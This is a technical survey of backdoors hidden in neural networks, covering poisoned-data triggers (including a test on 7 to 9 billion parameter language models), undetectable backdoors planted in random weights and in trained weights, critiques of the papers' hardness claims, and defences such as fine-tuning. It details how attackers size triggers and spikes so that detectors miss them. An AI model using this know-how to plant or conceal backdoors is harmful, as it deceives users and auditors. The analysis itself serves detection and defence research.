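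Triggers that only require words to be present are much easier to find in short texts. A text with 50 different words contains 2.1 million sets of five, so the defender can count only the sets that occur. For 5,000 texts this comes to about 11 billion sets, which takes eleven seconds. Checking every set of five from the vocabulary would take about 80,000 years. This shortcut does not work for parities, where the absence of a word matters as much as its presence.

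The attacker faces the same difficulty as the defender, since the network has to learn the trigger rule too. Kaneko (2026) proves a formal version of this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and training succeeds in installing it, then the training procedure is itself a fast algorithm for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. Poisoned labels therefore cannot install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn.

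Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that had the same form but different kinds of secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key was fully random, which makes learning the rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

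The theorem concerns reconstruction from examples marked as triggered or not, and a defender with a suspect dataset does not have those marks. The reconstruction produces a program that recognises triggers, which need not be a readable list of words. Still, the theorem makes noisy parities over many words an unlikely choice for an attacker who relies on poisoned labels.

Networks may also learn a cruder rule than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on a five-token trigger, and in the smallest model, just one of these tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were more selective, and further training might make any of them more so. When part of a trigger works, though, a defender can find the backdoor without searching every combination of tokens.

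### Where the gap remains

No published study appears to have run a sparse PCA test on poisoned training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) connects sparse PCA with backdoors, but in a network's weights. The case for a gap in poisoned data therefore rests on the idealised model. In that model, the gap matters when a trigger slightly shifts each of many scattered coordinates, and the defender has few samples and no clean statistics.

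The trigger must also be strong enough to work. Suppose the images are 224 by 224 in colour, so d = 150,528, and the trigger changes 200 scattered colour values with total size δ = 5. A classifier given the trigger direction could then tell triggered images from clean ones with error rates of about 0.6 percent. Each value shifts by 0.35 standard deviations, or roughly 23 of the 256 brightness levels. With a poison fraction of 2 percent, the spike strength is 0.49. If all constants are 1, exhaustive search needs about 5,500 images to detect this spike and covariance thresholding needs about 290,000. For sample sizes between these two, the trigger is detectable in principle but not by any known fast test of the covariance.

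Knowing the clean mean exactly would lower the number of images a fast test needs only to about 180,000, because so few images are poisoned. Knowing the clean covariance could help far more. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, comparing each pixel with its neighbour makes the spike about ten times as strong. The number of images needed is inversely proportional to the square of the spike strength, so covariance thresholding would need only about 3,000. Photographs are therefore a poor fit for the theory even when the trigger is sparse and faint. The random weights of an untrained network fit it much better because they are independent.

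## Backdoors hidden in the weights of random networks

Random weights fit the sparse PCA model exactly, with each neuron's weight vector as one sample. Goldwasser and colleagues use this in an appendix to their 2022 paper, where they imagine a company that builds a network for a client and secretly draws the weights from a spiked distribution instead of the prescribed one.

### The network and its backdoored version

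The honest network takes unit vectors as inputs and has a single hidden layer of n neurons. Each neuron has a d-dimensional weight vector g drawn from N(0, I). The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), so on an input x, each outputs ⟨g, x⟩ if this is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages the n outputs and classifies the input as positive if the average is above a threshold τ. Training sets only τ.

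The backdoored network differs only in its weight vectors, which come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). The attacker's secret key v is a random unit vector with k non-zero entries. The triggered version of an input x is x + λv, where λ is the size of the trigger, so the trigger changes the input in the same direction as the spike in the weights.

If a neuron's projection has mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The network's average therefore measures how widely the projections spread. σ is close to 1 on an ordinary input, so the average is close to 0.4. The trigger adds λ⟨g, v⟩ to each projection, which increases the spread, and the spike increases it further. If the average passes τ, the answer becomes positive. The trigger cannot turn a positive answer into a negative one, so Goldwasser and colleagues call this a one-way backdoor.

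They claim that the trigger works with high probability and that no fast test can detect the backdoor if planted clique is hard. The claim covers networks with n of order d, k = d^α for α between 0 and 1/2, θ = O(1) and λ above 1/θ. They support it with a proof sketch and write that they did not try to optimise the construction. The conference version calls the construction preliminary and leaves the details to the full version.

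### White-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing two training procedures, one honest and one backdoored, that each produce a random network. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if every polynomial-time test that reads the complete network, including its weights, has only a negligible advantage (in the strict cryptographic sense) in telling which procedure produced it. Black-box undetectability is weaker because it covers only tests that submit inputs and observe the outputs.

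A fast test for backdoored networks would also solve sparse PCA detection. Given n samples from either N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ), one could use them as weight vectors, set τ by the prescribed training procedure and run the test on the resulting network. This network has exactly the distribution of an honest one if the samples came from N(0, I), and exactly that of a backdoored one if they came from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). The test would therefore distinguish the two cases with the same error rates, without the loss incurred in the reductions from planted clique to sparse PCA.

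If a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, the backdoored network must be about as accurate as the honest one. Measuring accuracy on sample inputs is a fast test, so a noticeable loss of accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

A client could also demand proof that the company ran the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but the company could provide it honestly because it changed only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the client can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. These remedies prevent the backdoor without detecting it, so they work even if sparse PCA is as hard as theorists believe.

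### Which spikes stay hidden

The paper cites Brennan and Bresler for the claim that spiked and clean weights are indistinguishable when n is of order d, α is at most 1/2 and θ = O(1). Brennan and Bresler's theorems cover a narrower range. For k below √n and √d, they prove hardness only up to θ of about k/√n. When n is of order d, this bound is about d^(α − 1/2), which tends to zero for every α below 1/2. The hard region reaches a constant θ only when k is about √d or larger.

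Because O(1) is only an upper limit, the stated range includes spikes that shrink as d grows, and some of these stay hidden. But it also includes constants such as θ = 1, which the test based on the largest diagonal entry can detect. For example, in a network with a million inputs and a million neurons (n = d = 10⁶), a key with k = 32 entries of equal magnitude and θ = 1 raises the variance of the weights on each affected input by θ/k = 1/32, or about 0.031. In clean weights, the largest of a million such variances exceeds 1 by only about 2√(log d/n) = 0.007.

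The defender would detect the backdoor and also recover its entire key, except for an overall sign that doesn't affect how the trigger works. Each of the 32 affected inputs stands out by about 22 standard errors, so all of them are obvious. The covariance between any two of them is 0.031 in magnitude, with an error of about 0.001, so the signs of the key's entries are just as easy to read.

The same thing happens in much smaller networks. With n = d = 3,072, k = 9 and θ = 1, each affected variance rises by 0.111. A cut-off of 0.110 keeps the false alarm rate at 5 percent. Detection requires only one of the nine affected variances to cross this cut-off, and at least one does more than 99 percent of the time.

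For larger k, the increase in each variance becomes too small for this test, which stops working at about k = 135 in the million-input network with θ = 1. Covariance thresholding continues to work for somewhat larger k. Near k = √d = 1,000, no known fast test achieves strong detection, but the total-variance test still has a constant advantage. The definition of white-box undetectability requires the advantage to be negligible, but for n = d and θ = 1 it is about 0.28, however large the network is.

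A smaller θ reduces this advantage, but when n = d the total-variance test still has an advantage of about 0.28θ, which is negligible only if θ is. Since the claim requires λ to exceed 1/θ, the trigger would then have to grow faster than every power of d. The ReLU construction therefore cannot meet the paper's own definition with a trigger of reasonable size, though it can meet a weaker one that only requires the advantage to tend to zero. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee in these weaker terms for suitably chosen parameters.

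The difference between the two definitions matters if a company backdoors many networks. With θ = 0.03 in the million-input example, the total-variance test has an advantage of only 0.8 percent on a single network. But if every network from the company had such a backdoor, each with its own key, an auditor could detect the practice with error rates of 5 percent by adding up the results from about 24,000 networks. The auditor would not learn any of the keys.

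No correction to the stated range of θ seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### What a weaker spike does to the trigger

To stay in the hard region, an attacker must keep θ below about k/√n. Since λ must exceed 1/θ, the trigger must then be larger than √n/k, which is about d^(1/2 − α).

In the example with k = 32, k/√n is 0.032. A spike of θ = 0.03 is safely below what the known fast tests need for strong detection. Covariance thresholding, the best of them here, needs about 0.08 with its constant set to 1. But λ must exceed 33, which is a large change to an input of length 1. Each of the 32 affected coordinates changes by about 5.9, while a typical coordinate of a unit-length input with a million entries is only 0.001.

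The requirement is milder for larger k. With k = 316 (about d^0.42), the trigger only has to exceed about 3.2. The attacker could also choose k well above √d, which the claim excludes. For example, a key with 10,000 entries would allow θ = 0.5 and λ just above 2, though it would change one percent of the coordinates. Its entries would need mixed signs, because if they were all positive, the test that adds up each sample's coordinates would show a rise in variance of 0.005, with an error of only 0.0014.

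The condition λ > 1/θ comes from a loose step in the proof sketch. The triggered input x + λv has a component of about λ along v, so in the backdoored network the projections have variance

1 + λ²(1 + θ).

This assumes that x is nearly perpendicular to v, which is true of almost every input when v is a random sparse direction. Goldwasser and colleagues use only the bound σ ≥ λθ, but the standard deviation is always larger than λ, even for a tiny θ, so a much smaller trigger is enough. However, this also means that the trigger does not need the spike.

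### The same trigger on a clean network

In a clean network, the projections of the triggered input have variance 1 + λ², simply because the input has become longer. The average outputs on a triggered input are therefore

- clean weights: √(1 + λ²)/√(2π)
- spiked weights: √(1 + λ²(1 + θ))/√(2π).

The table compares them with 0.399, the average that both networks give without the trigger. The last column is for a network that rescales each input to length 1.

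| Spike strength θ | Trigger size λ | Clean network | Backdoored network | Backdoored network with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.691 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.892 | 1.197 | 0.535 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.568 | 0.402 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 13.57 | 13.77 | 0.405 |

The trigger raises the clean network's output by more than half as much as it raises the backdoored network's at θ = 1, and by about 98 percent as much at θ = 0.03. Where the spike is hard to detect, it therefore adds almost nothing to the trigger's effect.

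The key is also unnecessary. Without rescaling, the average output depends almost entirely on the input's length, so any change of length λ at right angles to x has nearly the same effect as the trigger. To match the key holder exactly, an outsider needs a change √(1 + θ) times as large, which is 41 percent larger at θ = 1 and 1.5 percent larger at θ = 0.03. The change can be even sparser than the trigger, since a large increase in one coordinate is enough.

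The threshold τ makes this worse. For unit-length inputs that are independent of the weights, the average output has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.58/√n, which is 0.0006 for a million neurons. If τ is more than about 0.002 away from 0.399, the network gives nearly all inputs the same label. If τ is closer, multiplying an input by 1.01 raises its average by 0.004 and makes the answer positive.

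These calculations are consistent with the paper's definition of a backdoor, which requires the trigger to change the backdoored network's answer but does not require a clean network to resist the same change. When θ = 0, the "backdoored" network is an honest one, so no test could detect a difference, but the trigger would still work. Goldwasser and colleagues' broader argument concerns honest training procedures that produce networks resistant to small changes in the input. An undetectable backdoor would be a serious problem for such procedures, but the procedure that produces the random ReLU network is not one of them.

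### Rescaling inputs to unit length

If the network first divides each input by its length, the trigger can no longer work by making the input longer. A clean network's average stays at 0.399 for almost any trigger. In the backdoored network, the average becomes

√(1 + θλ²/(1 + λ²))/√(2π).

The whole increase now comes from the spike, and even an enormous trigger can raise the average by a factor of at most √(1 + θ). The average is therefore at most 0.564 when θ = 1 and 0.405 when θ = 0.03. The proof sketch allows thresholds up to 1, which such a trigger could never reach.

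A useful threshold is close to 0.399, though, so a small increase can be enough. With θ = 0.03 and λ = 1, the average rises by 0.003, about five times its random variation of 0.0006. The trigger therefore changes most negative answers to positive ones if τ is near the middle of the clean outputs. At θ = k/√n and λ = 1, the increase is about 0.17k standard deviations, so it grows with k even though the spike stays at the edge of the hard region. Rescaling thus fixes much of the construction, since the spike is necessary, λ no longer has to exceed 1/θ, and known fast tests still cannot reliably detect the backdoor.

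However, an outsider who can read the weights still doesn't need the key. A ReLU's output is half its projection plus half the projection's absolute value. Averaged over all neurons, the first term is half the projection of the input onto the average weight vector. In a random network this average vector is not zero, and its length is about 1 when n = d. Anyone who can read the weights can compute it.

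The outsider can therefore choose the 32 inputs with the largest average weights and change them in the matching directions. At λ = 1, this raises the rescaled network's output by about 0.009, three times as much as the key does. Finding these inputs takes only one pass through the weights. If θ stays at k/√n, the key matches this method at about k = 200. If the outsider may change every coordinate, a change of size 0.01 along the average weight vector raises the output by about 0.005, more than the key does at size 1. The same changes also work on an honest network.

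The backdoor also stays secret only until a defender obtains a triggered input. Every triggered input contains the same vector λv. With λ = 1 and k = 32, each affected coordinate changes by about 0.18 before rescaling, compared with a typical value of 0.001, so a defender can read the key from a single triggered input. The defender can then measure the variance of the weights along that direction, where a spike of 0.03 is 21 times the random error.

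Eggen and colleagues add that no later peer-reviewed work has optimised the construction either, so its practical usefulness remains unverified.

### The Fourier feature construction

The paper's main white-box result uses a different network and a different assumption. The neurons apply a cosine to their projections instead of a ReLU, as in the random Fourier features that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The backdoored weights have a periodic pattern along a secret direction instead of extra variance. Adding the key to an input shifts the cosines by half a period, which reverses the sign of every neuron's output, so the trigger can change a positive answer to negative or a negative one to positive.

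Detecting the periodic pattern is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. A fast method for solving it would also give a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography intended to resist quantum computers also assumes that lattice problems of this kind are hard. Under this assumption, any efficient detector has only a negligible advantage, as the definition requires. Planted clique cannot give this guarantee for the ReLU network. The trigger can also be sparse in this construction, changing only d^ε coordinates for any fixed ε > 0, but the hardness does not come from the sparsity.

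This key is harder to detect, but its holder may have no advantage over outsiders. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues do not analyse whether someone without the key could change the answers just as easily. It reports that an efficient outsider can do better than the key holder in the Fourier construction, and credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

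## Whether the guarantee extends to trained networks

The proof for the random ReLU network uses sparse PCA samples as weight vectors, which works only because honest weights come from N(0, I). Trained weights depend on the data, the order of training examples and one another, and their distribution has no known formula. If standard normal vectors replaced a network's trained weights, it would classify images roughly at random, and a detector built for trained networks could give any answer on it.

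Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if backdoored networks are computationally hard to distinguish from those produced by the natural training algorithm. A proof for trained networks would therefore have to deal with the distribution of networks that algorithm produces, which is unknown. Two papers from May 2026 try to avoid this problem. One replaces the natural distribution with an artificial one, while the other keeps it and conjectures that distinguishing the networks is hard.

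### A clean reference made of noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, compares two altered copies of a trained image classifier. Let w be a column of d trained weights, those that feed one neuron. For each of n chosen columns, the two copies contain

- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is Gaussian noise from N(0, τ²I), and ξ is a normal random number with variance σ², drawn independently for each column. All n columns share s, a secret unit vector with k non-zero entries. Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves samples from N(0, I) in the first case and from N(0, I + θssᵀ) in the second, with θ = σ²/τ². This is exactly sparse PCA detection, with the columns as samples. Because the subtraction removes w, the argument also covers a defender who knows the original weights.

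The comparison is only useful if the noisy copy is free of backdoors. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest, and its margin is the difference between the two highest scores. If the noise changes every score by less than half the margin, the classifier still picks the same category. Choudhary and colleagues checked this on three kinds of network and three image datasets. The noisy copy agreed with the original on 97.2 to 99.97 percent of test images, and triggers made for the backdoored copy worked no better on the noisy copy than on the original.

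The theorem covers a fixed number of altered layers, each with a spike of strength θ = o(k√(log d/n)). If detecting such spikes in sparse PCA is hard, the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to zero, though it need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The hardness assumption is too broad when k is near √d, the largest value it allows. At k = √d, k√(log d/n) equals √(d log d/n), but a fast test based on the largest eigenvalue already detects spikes above √(d/n), which is lower. Some spikes near this end of the range therefore meet the theorem's condition even though the test detects them. Also requiring θ to stay well below √(d/n) would fix this.

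### The spikes in the experiments

The experiments used values of k near √d, and an appendix reports the ratio θ/k for each network. Multiplying this ratio by k gives the spike strengths θ in the table. The columns come from the first fully connected layer of ConvNet, a small convolutional network, and from the final layers of ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer.

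| Network | d | k | n | θ in the experiments | k√(log d/n) | √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 4,100 to 16,400 | 15 | 10 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 9,200 to 25,600 | 17 | 7 |
| ViT | 384 | 19 | 10 | 6,400 to 12,500 | 15 | 6 |

For ResNet-18, θ is at least 500 times the theorem's limit and more than 1,000 times the eigenvalue threshold. Choudhary and colleagues still consider their results compatible with the theorem. They point out that θ/k does not increase systematically with layer width, so θ does not grow faster than k.

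That reading is hard to accept because the condition compares θ with k√(log d/n), not with k. If n stayed at ten while d grew without limit, √(log d/n) would eventually exceed any constant, but a spike of 419k, the weakest for ResNet-18, would satisfy the condition only once d had more than 760,000 digits. If n instead grows as a power of d, as it does in the hidden layers of the paper's construction, √(log d/n) shrinks and a spike proportional to k violates the condition.

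With only ten columns, there is also little gap between what an exhaustive search and the eigenvalue test can detect. The bound on chance variance in an exhaustive search includes a term of order k log(d/k)/n, which is negligible when samples are plentiful. Here it is about 7, the same as the eigenvalue threshold. Knowing that s is sparse would therefore hardly help a defender, even one with unlimited computing power.

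### What the largest singular value would show

Suppose the defender has the original ResNet-18 weights, as the proof allows. Subtracting them and dividing by τ leaves a 512 × 10 matrix. If this matrix contains only noise, its largest singular value is about √512 + √10 ≈ 26. With the spike, it is typically between 300 and 510. Even with the weakest spike and a one-in-a-million unlucky draw of the ten coefficients ξ, it would be above 50. The defender doesn't need to know τ, because the second singular value shows how large the noise is. The singular vector matching the largest singular value would also estimate s with a squared correlation of about 0.99.

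Choudhary and colleagues recover s with nearly the same calculation when they check another of their assumptions. They subtract the noisy weights, which a defender could not do, rather than the original ones, but the noise makes little difference at these spike strengths.

To get below the eigenvalue threshold, the attacker would have to reduce σ/τ by a factor of at least 36. Reducing σ weakens the backdoor by the same factor, while increasing τ makes the noisy copy less reliable as a reference. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the noise moved no score by more than 0.22 on 99 percent of the test images, and the average margin was 6.6. With 36 times as much noise, the 0.22 would become about 8, which is more than the average margin, and the noisy copy would start to give different answers from the original.

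It is unclear what the test would show if the defender did not have the original weights. A final layer with ten columns has only ten singular values, and in a clean network the learned class weights account for all of them, so there is no background of pure noise against which a spike could stand out. The result would depend on how large the spike is relative to the trained weights, but the paper describes τ only as calibrated to their standard deviation and gives no figure. A defender might well have the original weights, though, if the attacker started from a published model.

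Measuring accuracy, a much simpler test, also separates the two copies in some settings. The noisy ResNet-18 classified 86.8 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, like the original, while the backdoored one averaged 78.3 percent. On SVHN the figures were 94.3 and 85.2 percent. If the theorem applied, no test this fast could distinguish the copies. The backdoor lowered ViT's accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every dataset, so the test would be much weaker for ViT.

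### Three existing detectors

Choudhary and colleagues also tested three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for one among the inputs, FeatureRE among the internal features, and UNICORN in both. They ran each detector on ten backdoored networks and ten noisy references for each of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The absolute value of the advantage averaged 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall.

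With only ten networks of each kind, this absolute value is rarely zero, even for a detector that guesses. A detector that raised alarms at random, at the same rates as Neural Cleanse, would average about 0.16, so Neural Cleanse's 0.14 is no better than chance. FeatureRE flagged either every network or none in most settings. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two settings, which could reflect a real ability to detect backdoors, but the evidence is weak with so few networks.

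These detectors mostly failed, but none of them examines the singular values of the weights, where a spike this strong should in theory appear. Because the experiments do not meet the theorem's condition, the detectors' failure cannot support the theorem.

### A public change of basis

All the experiments used a variant in which s is sparse only after a rotation R, not in the network's own coordinates. Of the new axes, k are the directions in which the trigger moves the network's features most, and the other d − k are chosen arbitrarily to complete the basis. Choudhary and colleagues treat R as public and argue that detection is as hard as without the rotation, because rotated standard normal noise is still standard normal noise.

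Rotation preserves the difficulty of sparse PCA only while the k relevant axes are unknown. The attacker picks these axes at random in the unrotated version, but in the rotated version they have a recognisable property. A defender who has R could try to find them by measuring how strongly the network's features respond along each axis. If that identified the right 22 axes for ResNet-18, ordinary PCA on those axes alone would work, without a search, once θ reached about √(22/10) ≈ 1.5.

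A more basic problem is that the written proof starts from samples whose spike lies along the first axis of the public basis. Anyone can detect that spike by measuring the variance of a single coordinate, so the proof reduces an easy problem to backdoor detection and does not show that detection is hard.

The paper adds that R varies unpredictably from one run to the next. This would help if R were secret, but the reduction would then need a new argument, because whoever carries it out would have to match the k special axes to a support they don't know.

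### Whether noisy weights count as clean

In the other May paper, Eggen and colleagues object to the noisy reference because its distribution of weights does not occur naturally. Suppliers do not normally add Gaussian noise to a finished network. A test that detected the noise would catch the backdoored networks, and its only extra false alarms would be on noisy copies that nobody distributes. That would be a successful detection by the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues.

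Choudhary and colleagues defend the reference by arguing that a backdoor is a property of a network's behaviour. If two networks give the same answer to every input, a sound detector must give them the same verdict, so it must pass the noisy copy whenever it would pass the original. A detector that cannot tell the noisy copy from the backdoored network must then be wrong about one of them. Cryptographers often prove impossibility with counterexamples of this kind.

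The argument works against a detector meant to be right about every possible network. A platform that screens uploaded models can tolerate mistakes on networks it will never receive. The proof also guarantees equal answers only on inputs with a large enough margin, which most inputs have.

### A conjecture about natural weights

Eggen and colleagues keep the natural distribution, so their null hypothesis is that a layer's weights come from whatever distribution training produces, with unknown covariance S. Under the alternative, the covariance is S′ + θvvᵀ, where S′ combines the learned covariance with a uniform background. The defender sees one set of weights, has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one. The conjecture is that, for some parameter settings, no practical test can reject the null hypothesis with a useful probability of success.

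They have no proof, and they say that one would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem. Nor do they have a definite range for θ, only the advice to keep it small. In a test on images of blood cells, raising θ from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 98 to 81 percent. (This θ is an absolute variance, not a multiple of the background variance as elsewhere.)

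This problem is difficult for a different reason from sparse PCA. The direction v is a sparse version of the one that separates two categories in the network's features, and Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong defender can estimate it and knows θ, so the defender doesn't have to search for it. The defender can quickly measure the variance of the weights along v, but it is hard to decide whether that variance is too large for a network without a backdoor. Training also produces large eigenvalues, one for each strong feature the network has learned, so an outlier is weak evidence of a backdoor.

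If the conjecture is true, it is because the defender lacks a clean reference, and more computing power would not help. Training a few dozen clean networks on similar data probably would, because the defender could then see how much variance normally lies along such directions, but the conjecture assumes the defender cannot do this.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all sixteen combinations of network, dataset and category pair tested. As with the random ReLU network, some of the triggers' effect did not depend on the backdoor. The same triggers moved between 0 and 96 percent of images into the target category on clean networks, compared with 85 to 100 percent on backdoored ones.

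### Backdoors that unlimited computation cannot reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues (July 2026) obtain a proof for deep networks by leaving the first layer untrained. This layer is a random Gaussian matrix A that compresses d input numbers to m, with m much smaller than d. Training can adjust all the later layers, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Because A is not trained, its clean distribution is known exactly, and the honest and backdoored procedures differ only in how they draw A.

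The secret is a vector z with entries ±1 for which Az is almost zero. The rows of A have too little variance along z, whereas a spike would give them too much. Adding z to an input changes every coordinate but leaves the output nearly the same. The construction does not use sparsity, and unlike an ordinary trigger, it does not let an attacker choose the output.

Planting z leaves little trace because a random A already sends many sign vectors close to zero. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors that A sends at least as close to zero as the planting requires. Planting multiplies the probability of each matrix A by a factor proportional to N(A), so the likelihood ratio is N(A) divided by its average. Bogdanov and colleagues show that N(A) varies very little between matrices, so this ratio has small variance. The lower bound for sparse PCA used the same kind of calculation. Here it shows that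 no test, however slow, has an advantage above √(m/d), up to a logarithmic factor.

The total-variance test, one of the weaker ones for sparse PCA, is fast and comes close to that limit here. It adds up the squared weights, and the missing variance lowers the expected sum by about m. The sum fluctuates by √(2md), so the test's advantage is of order √(m/d). In the demonstration on small pictures of clothing, with d = 784 and m = 256, the advantage would be about 0.16. With the same m and d = 150,528, it would be about 0.012, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

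In this construction, computational hardness preserves the key's usefulness rather than hiding the key. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the key z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those found with it.

If the attacker plants a stronger secret, slow tests may again detect what fast tests miss. In one experiment with d = 100 and m = 10, Az had length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the planted vector z, while the best of three search methods got the length down only to 0.03. A random matrix would almost never have such a vector, so an exhaustive search would expose the planting. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every fast test would still fail, but they leave the question open.

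### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot rely on detection can treat every network as suspect and try to remove any backdoor it may contain. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this can work when the correct answers follow a sufficiently regular rule. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input x. Without inspecting the weights, the defender picks a random r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If r varies widely enough, neither input reveals a trigger in x, and the difference is correct as long as the network is usually right. Photograph labels follow no such simple rule, so this method does not directly protect an image classifier.

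The usual practical remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the network put in the attacker's category before and after fine-tuning. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | ViT |
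|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 → over 99 | 93.5 → 40.3 | 99.6 → over 99 |
| SVHN | 75.5 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 3.1 | 95.5 → 63.6 |
| GTSRB | 75.0 → 4.9 | 60.8 → 21.9 | 70.8 → 56.2 |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two of the nine settings and had almost no effect in three. Accuracy on clean images does not reliably show a defender whether the backdoor is gone. For ConvNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 74.1 to 79.1 percent after a single pass, close to the original 80.2, but the backdoor still worked.

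Eggen and colleagues tried removing weights, limiting their size and adding noise to them, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5 percent. The backdoor usually still worked on more than 70 percent of triggered images. Limiting the size of the weights produced the largest reduction, from 88 to 35 percent in one setting. The trigger achieves 27 percent in that setting even on a clean network, so little of the backdoor was left. They also note that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it goes on long enough, since it eventually amounts to training the network again.
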